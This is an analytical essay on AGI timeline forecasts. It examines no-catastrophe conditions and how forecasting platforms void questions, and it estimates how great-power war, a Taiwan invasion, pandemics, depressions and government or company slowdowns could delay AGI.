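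In April 2025, the month of that forecast, the American government announced tariffs on imports from most of the world, then exempted computers and semiconductors within two weeks. Data centres also need steel and electrical equipment, so some costs could still rise. But tariffs don't cut off supply, and a company with enough money can pay the higher prices and keep to its schedule. The forecasters didn't say how large a supply-chain disruption had to be to count as "significant", so it's unclear whether the tariffs qualified.

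The 2026 Iran war was not a nuclear war and killed far less than 10% of humanity. It could have affected AI through energy prices, shipping or investment from the Gulf states. If it harmed the leading companies, the effect is hard to see in their results, since METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had sped up sharply by November.

That estimate doesn't rule out that the war slowed progress, which might have been even faster without it. A forecaster whose date slips by two months could blame the war, and critics would struggle to refute the claim, but a two-year slip would be much harder to explain this way.

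### Slowdowns that companies choose

Conditions about deliberate slowdowns are harder to apply, because companies routinely delay products for ordinary reasons. *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, published by Barnett and Besiroglu in 2022, illustrates the difficulty. It listed seven milestones, including high scores on mathematics tests and a robot that could load and unload a dishwasher. They offered to bet at even odds that no more than one would happen by the start of 2026, and offered a second bet, at different odds, that ran to 2030.

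A commenter who wanted to take the 2030 bet proposed cancelling it if there was evidence of a "deliberate or coordinated slowdown" by the major AI companies. Someone then pointed out that OpenAI had finished GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent months evaluating it before release, and asked whether that counted or whether several companies had to slow down. The reply was that the case was confusing because OpenAI seemed to have built the model very fast and then tested it slowly.

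The effect of a delay depends on which milestone is being forecast. Lifland and Jurkovic forecast when a company will have a superhuman coder internally, so holding back a finished model for months of testing doesn't delay their milestone, and may not slow research if staff can use the model meanwhile. The Forecasting Research Institute defines AGI as a commercially available system, so the same testing would delay AGI itself. This distinction also applies to OpenAI's decision in 2026 to shelve a model after safety tests, and to proposals for waiting periods between models.

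The proposed condition did not affect the outcome of the bet. Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu in December 2023, long before either deadline. OpenAI's caution may have met a literal definition of a deliberate slowdown, but it did not keep Barnett and Besiroglu from losing.

Government restrictions can be just as hard to classify. In its 2026 survey on risk, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. On 12 June, shortly after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Both were already public, so the directive didn't count as restricting an initial release. That result is strict but predictable, whereas a condition that excluded "government slowdowns" would have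 left people arguing about whether limiting foreign nationals' access slows development.

### Disasters that AI causes

AI might also cause a disaster before AGI arrives. Suppose a faulty AI system shuts down a power grid, hundreds of people die, and governments ban large training runs for three years. A forecaster who assumed no catastrophe might say that the condition had failed. A critic could reply that the disaster resulted from AI progress, which the forecaster was supposed to be predicting.

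A forecast that excludes only disasters unrelated to AI is still ambiguous, because people may disagree about whether AI caused a disaster. One Samotsvety member set aside AI misalignment but still thought more advanced AI would raise the risk of other catastrophes, for example through its use in nuclear command and control. A nuclear war started by an AI system's false alarm would be both a nuclear catastrophe and an AI catastrophe. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, some forecasters thought AI was becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that they could hardly imagine one without it, while others thought the non-AI dangers were substantial. The median expert attributed about 67% of this century's catastrophic risk to AI if AI progresses rapidly, and about 30% if it progresses slowly.

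A threshold can also be too low. The institute's panel also forecast an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by the end of 2050 and thought that, if it happened, it was as likely as not to happen by 2035. If such an event voided a timeline forecast, the forecast would probably be void by 2050, the same panel's median year for AGI, even though an accident that killed 50 people might not slow AI development at all.

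For a forecast of timing, a disaster's size and cause matter less than what governments and companies do afterwards. A condition could therefore count an AI-caused disaster only if it led to a large, measurable loss of chips, money, researchers or permission to develop AI. Anyone asking whether AI development will bring about its own halt needs an unconditional forecast, because such a condition excludes some of the cases in which it does.

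### When a condition becomes an excuse

Critics can object that a vague condition lets a forecaster avoid ever being proved wrong. Something bad happens in most decades, so anyone who misses a date can find a pandemic or a trade dispute to blame. Forecasters also have no reason to mention such events when their prediction comes true.

This selective use of a condition can make a poor record look good. If someone makes 20 forecasts, each with 80% confidence, and gets 12 right, their success rate is 60%, so they were overconfident. But if they blame disruptions for five of the eight misses and drop them, 12 of the remaining 15 forecasts are correct, which is exactly 80%. To prevent this, a failed condition has to void successful forecasts as well as unsuccessful ones.

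Barnett included disruptions in his personal forecast, so a war would not void it. In the discussion of the bet, he gave 2047 as his median for AI that radically transforms the human condition, but about 2034 as the most likely year. He thought there was a good chance of no major delay, but attributed the gap to the many things that might cause one, such as regulation and war. Readers can therefore infer little from the median alone about how fast he expected the technology to improve.

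Conditions are useful because they let people test the technical part of a forecast. Suppose a compute-centric model predicts AGI in 2032, assuming computing power grows at a certain rate, and a blockade then halves that rate. If AGI doesn't arrive by 2032, that is little evidence about whether the model correctly related compute to capability. Counting the forecast as a failure would penalise the modellers for not predicting a blockade, which they never tried to do.

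But a modeller can run that test without cancelling the forecast, by putting the compute that companies actually had into the model and checking whether its output matches the AI systems that followed. If it does, the model passes a technical test even though its original date was wrong. If it doesn't, the blockade can't explain the mismatch, because the model was given the actual compute. Survey medians are harder to test this way because respondents gave dates without stating how much compute or money they expected, so when a survey's condition is vague, critics have nothing else to check.

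### How platforms cancel forecasts

Forecasting platforms have formal rules for conditions that fail. In an example from Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023), users forecast whether the value of Alphabet, Google's parent company, would fall below $1 trillion. They gave a 56% chance if the rival search engine Bing reached a 5% market share by March 2024, and 44% if it did not. If Bing falls short, Metaculus scores only the 44% forecast and annuls the other, meaning that it closes it without a score.

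Annulling a conditional question when its condition fails rewards forecasters for reporting the probability of AGI given that the condition holds, which is the correct answer to the question. Forecasters who expect no score after a collapse have the same incentive even if their question is unconditional. The incentive is weak if the condition is unlikely to hold, because forecasters will probably never be scored.

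Publishing both a conditional and an unconditional forecast also makes excuses harder, because the unconditional one can be scored whether or not a catastrophe happens. If someone publishes only a no-catastrophe date, a catastrophe leaves nothing to score.

A disruption can void a forecast that has already proved correct. For example, a question might be about whether AGI will arrive by the end of 2030, on the condition that China does not blockade Taiwan by then. If AGI arrives in 2028 and China blockades Taiwan in 2029, a correct forecast is annulled. The question's writer could avoid this by counting only blockades that come before AGI, but that would turn it into an AGI-first question, which usually favours early dates. Keeping the fixed window means annulling a few correct forecasts.

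Metaculus annuls a question when the facts are clear but a key assumption has failed, and resolves it as "ambiguous" when the facts are unclear. It scores neither. The site recommends stating in advance what happens if an assumption fails. Metaculus' *Question Writing* also advises writers to plan for unexpected events, and says the site normally rejects questions that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve. Deciding whether Covid-19 was a "major negative disruption" to science would take much longer.

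If someone is given discretion to decide whether a disruption was large enough, people may still dispute that decision. Steptoe's *It's Not on the House* describes an unclear market on Kalshi, an American prediction market, where the company used its discretion to pay 74 cents to holders of "no" contracts and 26 cents to holders of "yes" contracts. A trader who had backed "yes" complained to the federal regulator and sought about $3,700. Even ordinary words can be unclear. According to *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, two people who bet in 2016 on whether a restaurant would "regularly" sell cultured meat by the end of 2021 needed an arbiter to settle what the terms meant.

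### A condition that people could check

The *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) shows how precise such terms can be. Its two sides are betting on whether American real GDP per person will, by the end of 2033, rise at least 15% above the highest level recorded up to a year earlier. They named the official data series and agreed to use a later, more thorough estimate for results between 14.5% and 15.5%. If the government stops publishing the series, a neutral arbiter will decide. Measuring from the previous peak means a rebound like the one after Covid-19 won't count as explosive growth.

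The bet has no catastrophe clause, so the side betting against fast growth would win if a war or an AI ban prevented it. The 4:1 odds therefore imply an unconditional 20% chance of fast growth.

A no-catastrophe clause could be just as precise about the inputs to AI. In Remmelt and Marcus, *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, one sign of a crash is a quarter in which Nvidia's data-centre revenue falls below $8.5 billion. They chose revenue because large companies publish it and anyone can verify it. But a single company's revenue can fall for other reasons. Marcus gave Remmelt about a 4% chance of winning, mostly to allow for one of the companies collapsing through fraud or internal turmoil rather than a market crash. Total sales across several chip companies would be a safer measure.

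But a fall in spending can't be enough by itself. Investors might stop buying chips because AI had disappointed them, and a clause based only on spending would then excuse the mistake the forecast should be judged on. A good clause would require both an outside event and a measured loss. For example, the condition could fail if a war, pandemic, natural disaster or government order cuts worldwide sales of AI chips to less than half their previous peak for a full year. Bans on training runs may not affect chip sales, so for those the clause could instead specify the size of the prohibited runs and how long the ban must last.

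Such a clause would also need a start date, a rule for voluntary pauses and someone to settle disputes. The Forecasting Research Institute lets a majority of its panel decide whether AGI exists, and a panel could judge disruptions the same way. It should do so every year, before anyone knows whether the forecast will turn out wrong, so that the outcome can't influence its judgment.

Voiding the whole forecast is often too drastic. If a one-year chip embargo interrupts a 20-year forecast, the other 19 years still provide useful evidence. The clause could instead extend the deadline by the estimated delay, as building contracts often do when a storm stops work. With a one-year delay, a forecaster who predicted AGI by 2040 would have until 2041, and would still be wrong if AGI came in 2050.

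## The chance that war, pandemic or depression delays AGI

To estimate how much the risk of war lowers the chance of AGI by a given date, a forecaster multiplies the chance of a war by the chance that it would delay AGI past that date if AGI would otherwise have arrived in time. The same method applies to pandemics and depressions. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) treats a depression this way, then multiplies the probability of avoiding such a delay by the probabilities of overcoming nine other obstacles.

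Forecasters have put numbers on many of these events. Few have estimated the delays, so the second factor needs a rough model.

### How often a delay carries AGI past a date

Suppose AGI would otherwise arrive at some point in the next *H* years, with every moment equally likely. Suppose also that an interruption is equally likely at any moment in the same period, and that it adds *D* years to the wait, where *D* is no more than *H*. AGI misses the date only if it was due in the last *D* years and the interruption came first. The chance of this is

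*D*(2*H* − *D*) / (2*H*²).

In this model, a two-year delay makes AGI miss a five-year deadline 32% of the time but a twenty-year deadline only 9.5% of the time, because over twenty years the delayed AGI usually still arrives in time. Even a permanent halt would make AGI miss the deadline no more than 50% of the time, since AGI arrives before the catastrophe in half of the cases.

The interruption is also more likely to happen over a longer period. At a constant rate, an event with a 20% chance in five years has a 59% chance in twenty. If it causes a two-year delay, the products are 6.4% for the five-year date and 5.6% for the twenty-year date. A twenty-year forecast is therefore about as exposed to a temporary shock as a five-year one.

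This is not true of disasters from which AI development never recovers, and the even spread of dates is a simplification. Someone who expects AGI just before the deadline should use a larger second factor, because even a short delay would push it past that date.

### War between great powers

Two world wars have begun since 1900, a rate of 1.6% a year. At that rate, the chance of another is about 8% over five years and 27% over twenty. There would also be about a 27% chance of going 81 years without one, so the 81 years since the last world war are weaker evidence of lasting peace than they seem. Counting the Korean War, in which American and Chinese troops fought each other, would raise the rate to 2.4%.

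Forecasters give a slightly lower estimate. The combined forecast on Metaculus' *Will there be a "World War Three" before 2050?* was 22% in September 2026, down from 25% in June. If the risk is the same every year, 22% means 1.1% a year, or 5% over five years and 19% over twenty. Users list the approach of AGI among the factors that make such a war more likely. If they are right, the risk is higher in futures where AGI is close.

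Metaculus also has questions about war between the United States and China. In mid-November 2025, 575 users together gave a 15% chance in MetaculusOutlooks and TomL (2021), *Will there be a US-China war before 2035?*, which is about 9% over five years at a constant rate. A separate group of 60 users also gave a 15% chance of war before 2050, which on its own implies about 13% over twenty years. Together, the two forecasts would imply no risk between 2035 and 2050. Individual users may still have been consistent, since the groups were different, but the mismatch shows that the long-range forecasts are only loosely consistent with each other.

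The chance also depends heavily on how large a conflict has to be to count. A related forecast shown beside Metaculus' *Will a new war or a substantial escalation to a previous war* (2025) gave a 49% chance that armed conflict between the two countries would kill at least 100 people before 2050. A collision at sea followed by an exchange of fire could kill that many without delaying chip shipments.

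Expert polls sound more alarming, but they are hard to convert into probabilities. *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey conducted in November and December 2025 by the Atlantic Council, an American foreign-policy institute. More than 40% of the 447 respondents expected a world war within ten years, but that figure doesn't show how likely each of them thought it was.

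The Council on Foreign Relations, another American institute, asked about likelihood more directly. In its *Preventive Priorities Survey 2026* (Stares, 2025), some 620 experts collectively gave a severe crisis over Taiwan and armed clashes between Russia and a NATO country each an even chance of happening in 2026. They could choose only low, even or high likelihood, and they rated 28 of the 30 listed conflicts even or high. The organisers had chosen all 30 as plausible, which may have pushed the ratings up. Stimson Center's *Top Ten Global Risks* for the same year left out Taiwan. Even a severe crisis might not lead to war, and a war might not last long enough to delay AGI much.

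A reasonable range for the chance of a great-power war is therefore 5–9% over five years and 13–27% over twenty. The length of the delay is much less certain. *Great power conflict problem profile summary and highlights* stresses that a few past wars had vastly higher death tolls than the rest, and delays to AI probably vary just as widely. The two world wars lasted four and six years. With a five-year delay, the model gives a second factor of 50% for the five-year date and 22% for the twenty-year date. Multiplying these by the chances of war gives about 2.5–4.5% and 3–6%.

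### An invasion or blockade of Taiwan

A smaller war could matter as much if it took place in Taiwan. The island makes about 70% of the world's advanced chips, which McGuire and Ottinger, in *Formosa*, call "arguably the key bottleneck" to building bigger computers for AI. The factories are extremely expensive, take years to build and depend on specialised staff and imported supplies, so other countries can't quickly replace them. A Chinese invasion could stop production even if the factories survived. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect that the sanctions imposed in response would shut down most of the world's AI chip production, even if the war didn't spread.

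#### Invasion

Forecasts of a full-scale Chinese invasion of Taiwan fell during 2025. In a copy from July 2025 or earlier, the Metaculus question casens (2022), *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?*, showed a 20% chance by 2028, 30% by 2030 and 41% by 2035. By mid-November, the 2028 figure had halved to 10%. A few months without an invasion can explain only part of that fall. If the risk were constant over the 25 months covered by the 10% forecast and continued at the same rate, the chance over five years would be about 22%.

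In *US officials deem Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely*, a story of 1 October 2026 that The Jerusalem Post carried, Reuters reported that American officials also thought an invasion before 2028 was increasingly unlikely. They thought so partly because an anti-corruption campaign had set back China's military, and partly because Beijing wanted to see who would win Taiwan's 2028 election. They expected the danger to rise from 2028 if Taiwan's ruling party, which China dislikes, won again.

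Those views fit with a May report from Axios, cited in *Will China Really Invade Taiwan in the Next 5 Years?* (Kapper, 2026), that some of President Trump's advisers feared a Chinese move on Taiwan within five years. One adviser said the American chip supply chain would not be ready. If most of the risk lies after 2027, a conflict over Taiwan is a small threat to a forecast of AGI by the end of that year and a much larger threat to a forecast of AGI in 2031.

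Others put the risk higher. Traders on Manifold's *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan before 2030?* gave it a 32% chance in May 2026. Manifold uses play money, so traders have little reason to correct a price, and this figure deserves less weight than the one from Metaculus. McGuire and Ottinger cite a forecast by about 800 people that put the risk at 37% within ten years, and McGuire's own estimate is 25%.

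In the Atlantic Council survey, 70% of respondents agreed that China will try to take Taiwan by force within ten years, up from 65% a year earlier and 50% two years earlier. The average probability respondents would give could still be much lower than 70%. If those who agreed put the chance at 55% and the rest put it at 10%, the average would be about 42%. Only 21% of respondents agreed strongly. von Sydow (2024), in *Is a conflict over Taiwan drawing near?*, found a similar pattern in forecasts from 2013 to 2023, with many experts expecting some use of force within ten years while forecasters still rated the overall risk of war as low.

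The higher figures are hard to reconcile with forecasts of war between the United States and China. McGuire and Ottinger cite a Metaculus forecast of a 62% chance that the United States would intervene if China invaded Taiwan. Multiplying that by the 37% chance of an invasion gives a 23% chance of a war over Taiwan alone within ten years, but Metaculus users gave only 15% to a US-China war from any cause before 2035. McGuire's own estimates (25% for invasion and 50% for intervention) give 12.5%, which fits better and is some reason to prefer the lower end of the range.

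A fair estimate for an invasion is 13–22% over five years. The lower figure spreads McGuire's 25% evenly over his ten years, and the upper one extends the November 2025 Metaculus forecast. Over twenty years, the range is 25–60%. The low end assumes that all the risk falls in the first decade, as it might if China has a limited window of opportunity. The high end applies the 37% to both decades.

#### Blockade and quarantine

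China could also put pressure on the island without landing troops. In November 2025, a group of 90 Metaculus users gave a 40% chance of a full-scale blockade before 2030 and 70% before 2035. Both forecasts imply a chance of about 12% a year. Continuum Economics' *Taiwan*, a consultancy's note from 2026, puts the chance of an invasion or full blockade during 2027 lower, at 5–10%.

A quarantine, in which China's coastguard stops and inspects ships, would be milder still. In a later note, Continuum Economics raised its estimate of the chance of a full quarantine in 2027–28 from 10–15% to 20%, and said a quarantine might not lead to sanctions.

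How much a disruption would slow AI depends on how long it lasts. The German Marshall Fund's *If China Attacks Taiwan* compares two scenarios. In the first, China tries to quarantine Taiwan's main ports, American warships escort merchant vessels through, and both sides back down after dozens of Chinese and Taiwanese personnel die. Chip exports might hardly suffer. In the second, China begins an invasion with missile strikes on Taiwan's military and on American forces in Japan and Guam, and the invasion fails after several months. That could damage the chip industry for years.

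If there were a 12% chance of a blockade each year, and every blockade delayed AI developers by a full year, there would be about an 8% chance of a blockade pushing AGI past a five-year date. Most blockades would probably cause a shorter delay, since China would suffer too and either side could back down, so the 8% is better read as an upper limit. It also overlaps with the risk of invasion, which a blockade might precede.

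#### The delay from an invasion

To allow for the chips that developers already have, suppose an invasion has no effect for a year and then delays AGI by three years. In the model, AGI now has to be due both more than a year after the invasion and in the last three years of the period. The second factor is then 30% for a five-year date and 13% for a twenty-year one, so the products are about 4–7% and 3–8%.

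A war might also speed AI up if governments spent heavily on military research. Traders on Manifold's play-money market *Would a China-Taiwan war shorten AI timelines?* put the chance of that at 18%. One of them argued that such a war would probably be too short for military research to outweigh the loss of chips. The market is tiny, so this is weak evidence, but if the figure is roughly right, it lowers the estimates by about a fifth.

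### Pandemics

The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed perhaps 50 million people, and no pandemic since has killed so many so quickly. One such event in a little over a century suggests a rate of about 1% a year, the usual estimate. At that rate, the chance of another such pandemic is 5% over five years and 18% over twenty.

Metaculus users have given a similar answer indirectly. In a forecast shown beside Metaculus' *How much will world population decline after World War 3* (2021), they predicted the most people that any single pandemic will kill in one year between 2022 and 2121. The median was 38.2 million, from only 22 users. This implies an even chance that at least one year in that period will exceed 38.2 million deaths, or about 0.7% a year, which gives 3% over five years and 13% over twenty. A pandemic of that size would still kill a smaller share of the world's population than the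 one in 1918, whose share would be more than 200 million people today.

There is no historical rate for engineered pandemics. Hadshar reports that forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave a 0.8% chance that an engineered pathogen will kill more than 10% of humanity by 2100, and a 1% chance that a natural one will. Because funders worried about spreading dangerous information, the organisers asked these questions only once, in a survey after the main tournament, so the forecasters never debated their answers in teams. If the 0.8% risk is spread evenly between now and 2100, it comes to about 0.05% over five years and 0.2% over twenty.

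The risk probably isn't spread evenly over time, because the tools for making pathogens are becoming cheaper and AI may make them easier to use. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected the risk from natural pandemics to fall and the risk from engineered ones to rise as AGI approached, and gave pandemics as a whole a 10% chance of derailing AGI by 2043. Estimates of the worst case differ by a factor of 330. The philosopher Toby Ord put the risk of an existential catastrophe from an engineered pandemic at 3.3% by 2120, while the tournament's figure for human extinction from one by 2100 was 0.01%. Ord's definition is broader and his period longer, but neither difference comes close to explaining the gap.

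The 0.8% also leaves out smaller attacks, which matters more for AGI timelines. An engineered virus that killed 20 million people would fall far short of killing 10% of humanity, but it might close factories and borders for longer than a natural outbreak of the same size, because governments would fear a second release. The total for pandemics should therefore be somewhat above the natural rate.

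The delay is likely to be short, given how little Covid-19 slowed the growth of training compute. A repeat of the 1918 flu would be worse, partly because it killed so many young adults, and chip factories and data-centre construction need workers on site. If the delay is one year, the second factor is 18% for a five-year date and 5% for a twenty-year one. The event chances are 3–5% and 13–18% respectively, so the product is below 1% for both dates. If a pandemic were twice as likely, the product would still be below 2%.

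### Depressions

Economists have no agreed line between a deep recession and a depression, so the historical frequency of depressions depends on which slumps count. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assume one depression every 200 years, which gives about a 10% chance of one over twenty years. If the slumps that began in 1873 and 1929 both count, the United States has had two depressions in about 150 years, which gives a 23% chance over twenty years. Over five years, the two rates give chances of about 2.5% and 6%.

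A depression would slow AI development by reducing investment. Training a leading model and building its data centres require enormous spending years before the returns arrive, and investors cut such spending first. The 1930s give some idea of how large the slowdown could be. American inventors filed over a third fewer patent applications in 1933 than in 1929, and the number had recovered only a little by the end of the decade.

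If research runs a quarter below its earlier pace for eight years, it loses two years of progress. Patent counts may exaggerate the loss, since inventors short of money could have kept working and skipped the filing fees. But AI research may be more vulnerable than invention in general was then, because so much of its progress comes from a few companies that spend heavily on computing power.

With a two-year delay, the second factor is 32% for the five-year date and 9.5% for the twenty-year date, and the product is 1–2% for both. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated 5% by 2043 because they thought a depression would have a 50% chance of delaying AGI past that year. Their higher figure is consistent with their view that transformative AGI was barely achievable by 2043 even if all went well. In the few futures where it was on course to arrive in time, a small delay could make it late.

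The fall in AI shares in late 2026 was a much milder shock. According to 24/7 Wall St., the PHLX index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November. The Dow Jones index of American industrial companies lost nearly 90% between 1929 and 1932. A fall in share prices slows AI only if companies can no longer raise money and start to cancel orders for chips and data centres, which usually takes more than two months to show.

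### The estimates side by side

| Event | Chance in 5 years | Chance in 20 years | Assumed delay | Pushes AGI past a 5-year date | Pushes AGI past a 20-year date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great-power war | 5–9% | 13–27% | 5 years | 2.5–4.5% | 3–6% |
| Invasion of Taiwan | 13–22% | 25–60% | 3 years, after a year's lag | 4–7% | 3–8% |
| Pandemic on the scale of 1918 | 3–5% | 13–18% | 1 year | Under 1% | Under 1% |
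| Depression | 2.5–6% | 10–23% | 2 years | 1–2% | 1–2% |

The last two columns apply to futures in which AGI would otherwise have arrived in time. If AGI would otherwise have a 40% chance of arriving by the date, the overall forecast falls by 0.4 times the figures in those columns. The rows overlap, so adding them would count some futures twice. An American war with China over Taiwan belongs in both of the first two rows, and either kind of war could cause a depression.

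The assumed delays are the weakest part of the table. If replacing Taiwan's factories delayed AGI by five years instead of three, the range for the twenty-year date would rise to 5–12%. The range for the five-year date would hardly change, because a three-year delay already makes most of the difference over that period. Forecasters who expect AGI later therefore have more reason to study how quickly the chip industry could recover, while those who expect it soon have more reason to study whether China will attack at all.

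### Why the tournament's catastrophe figures are much lower

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median superforecaster in October 2022 gave a 0.85% chance that a catastrophe would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year span by 2030. The chance was 3.85% by 2050 and 9.05% by 2100. If 0.85% were the chance that a no-catastrophe assumption fails by 2030, the assumption would hardly matter.

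The tournament's threshold for a catastrophe is far too high to capture most wars that could delay AGI. The median forecast from 27 Metaculus users was that a third world war, if one happened by 2050, would reduce the world's population by 4.23%, or around 350 million people. A war that deadly would still not count as a catastrophe in the tournament. An invasion of Taiwan would be even less likely to count. McGuire and Ottinger multiply a 37% chance of invasion by a 50% chance that the United States intervenes and a 5% chance that the war then turns nuclear, which gives a 0.9% chance of nuclear war over Taiwan. On those numbers, 39 out of 40 invasions would not lead to a nuclear war, but nearly all invasions would threaten the supply of AI chips.

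The tournament's total also includes disasters that AI causes. The median superforecaster put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.01% by 2030, 0.73% by 2050 and 2.13% by 2100. The 2100 figure is nearly a quarter of the total. The share is larger for experts, since AI specialists gave an AI catastrophe a 12% chance by 2100, and McGuire and Ottinger quote 20% as the experts' total for all causes.

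Many of those disasters would come after AGI, so they could not delay it. The superforecasters' answers suggest that they agreed. In the follow-up survey, their median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 1% assuming AGI arrives by 2070, more than four times the 0.225% that the same people had given without that assumption. A forecaster who lowers the probability of AGI to allow for the tournament's total is therefore partly counting disasters that AGI itself might cause.

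Subtracting the AI figures leaves a roughly 0.84% chance of catastrophe by 2030 and 3.1% by 2050. This removes slightly too much, since an AI disaster could also come before AGI and delay it. At the remaining rate, the chance of a catastrophe within five years is about 0.5%, and in up to half of those cases AGI would come first. The chance that an invasion of Taiwan pushes AGI past a five-year date is around ten times as high.

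## The chance that governments or companies halt AI development

Governments or companies would usually halt AI development because of something AI has done or might soon do, whereas wars, pandemics and depressions mostly happen for reasons unrelated to how close AGI is. A government that sees no reason to restrict chatbots may ban large training runs after AI systems start hacking hospitals.

If alarm about AI grows as AGI approaches, a short timeline reduces the chance of a policy halt proportionally less than the chance of a war. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the chance of a halt is 2% in an ordinary year but 15% in each of the last two years before AGI is due, when AI is visibly taking over research. The chance of a halt before AGI is then 29% if AGI is due in three years and 50% if it is due in twenty. The corresponding chances of a world war, at the historical rate of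 1.6% a year, are about 5% and 28%.

### How far each kind of halt could move the date

The mildest measures delay AI development by days or weeks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a law for leading AI developers that includes a "speed limit" on AI that improves AI. After building a much stronger model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Its researchers could keep working with older models during that time, so the work would be delayed by less than the full waiting period.

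Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI already speeds up progress at Anthropic 1.7-fold. If a new model would raise the speed-up to 2-fold, waiting 75 days to use it would mean working at 85% of the possible pace, a loss of roughly 11 days. If the model would raise the speed-up to 3-fold, the loss would be roughly 32 days. The rule would matter most if each model could build its successor within weeks, because five successive generations would still take at least 300 to 450 days, however capable the models were.

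A cap on training limits the computing power that a developer may use for one training run. It could delay AGI by years, but it becomes less effective over time because developers can still improve their algorithms. Algorithmic efficiency has recently been tripling roughly every year, according to the Astral Codex Ten comparison. If that continued, a developer limited to a tenth of the compute needed for AGI with today's methods could build it in about two years, and one limited to a hundredth could do so in about four. A cap that also covered experiments would stay effective for longer, since researchers need compute to find better algorithms.

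*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman instead want shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans, with companies proving their safeguards before they cross each threshold. Such limits might not delay AGI, because they would mainly restrict what comes after it.

A national moratorium stops AI development in only one country, so its effect on when *anyone* builds AGI depends on that country's lead. Senator Bernie Sanders has pushed for a moratorium in the United States that would make the most advanced AI illegal (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Suppose American companies are two years from AGI and a Chinese company is nine months behind them. If the Americans stop and the Chinese company continues at the same speed, AGI comes nine months late. If a chip shortage halves the Chinese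 company's speed, its remaining 2.75 years of work take 5.5 years, and AGI comes three and a half years late.

Only an enforced international ban could plausibly delay AGI by decades. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk based on work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a treaty under which an international body would monitor AI development, enforce a ban on large training runs and restrict research. The research limits would address the main weakness of capping the size of training runs. Countries that broke the treaty could face sanctions or even have their infrastructure destroyed. The speaker concedes that inspectors might struggle to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work.

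Scott Alexander estimates in *My AI Opinions* that a good pause could gain 20 to 50 years. He has in mind an agreement between the United States and China to monitor each other's data centres and train new models at a slow, agreed rate. He is less hopeful about a complete stop, because better algorithms would eventually let small groups outside both countries' control get ahead.

A pause that long would also leave more time for other disasters. For a 30-year pause, Alexander puts the chance that humanity destroys itself at 5% each from bioweapons, nuclear weapons and social decline. He calls these "fake numbers", but if the three risks are independent, the combined risk is about 14%. A forecaster who allows for a long ban therefore has to raise the chance that a catastrophe prevents AGI.

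### What has delayed AI so far

By early December 2026, companies had delayed some work by weeks, and no government had imposed a general slowdown. Anthropic postponed pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company used the time to fix more than 18,000 security issues, and that Amodei denied any safety incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also adopted a 14-day version of its proposed waiting period, delayed full internal use of one model and paused the general release of new ones.

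Anthropic's postponement can have delayed AGI by at most about six weeks, unless the company extends it. If METR is right that Anthropic was progressing at twice its historical rate, six weeks equals three months of progress at the old pace. The postponement could also have no effect on the date of the first AGI, if another company builds it first.

Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model fell short in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers waited about a month, but the company's research may have continued at full speed.

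Other proposals would prepare for a slowdown without starting one. In July, employees of the leading AI companies published the letter "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Willison (2026) reports 1,324 signers, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

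OpenAI supported the letter in a statement that Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The company believes AI could at some point accelerate so much that "the world will need to pace the rate of AI advancement". Anthropic had already called in June for a globally coordinated way to pause, as Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). If governments build the tools for a coordinated pause, a later halt will be easier to enforce.

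The American government has so far preferred voluntary promises. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that on 29 September six companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The White House is considering whether to make the accord binding, according to *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine). Even then, audits would slow development only if a bad result could stop a training run.

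British Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants countries to agree on a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. According to his office, it would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. It includes no ban or cap, so it may not delay AGI even if countries sign it.

Since 19 November, the United States has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double if it loses access to such data centres completely. The rule doesn't stop the leading American developers from continuing, so by itself it should hardly change the date of the first AGI. But it could make an American moratorium far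 more effective, because the delay from a moratorium depends on how fast the developers behind the leaders can progress.

### The few forecasts of a halt

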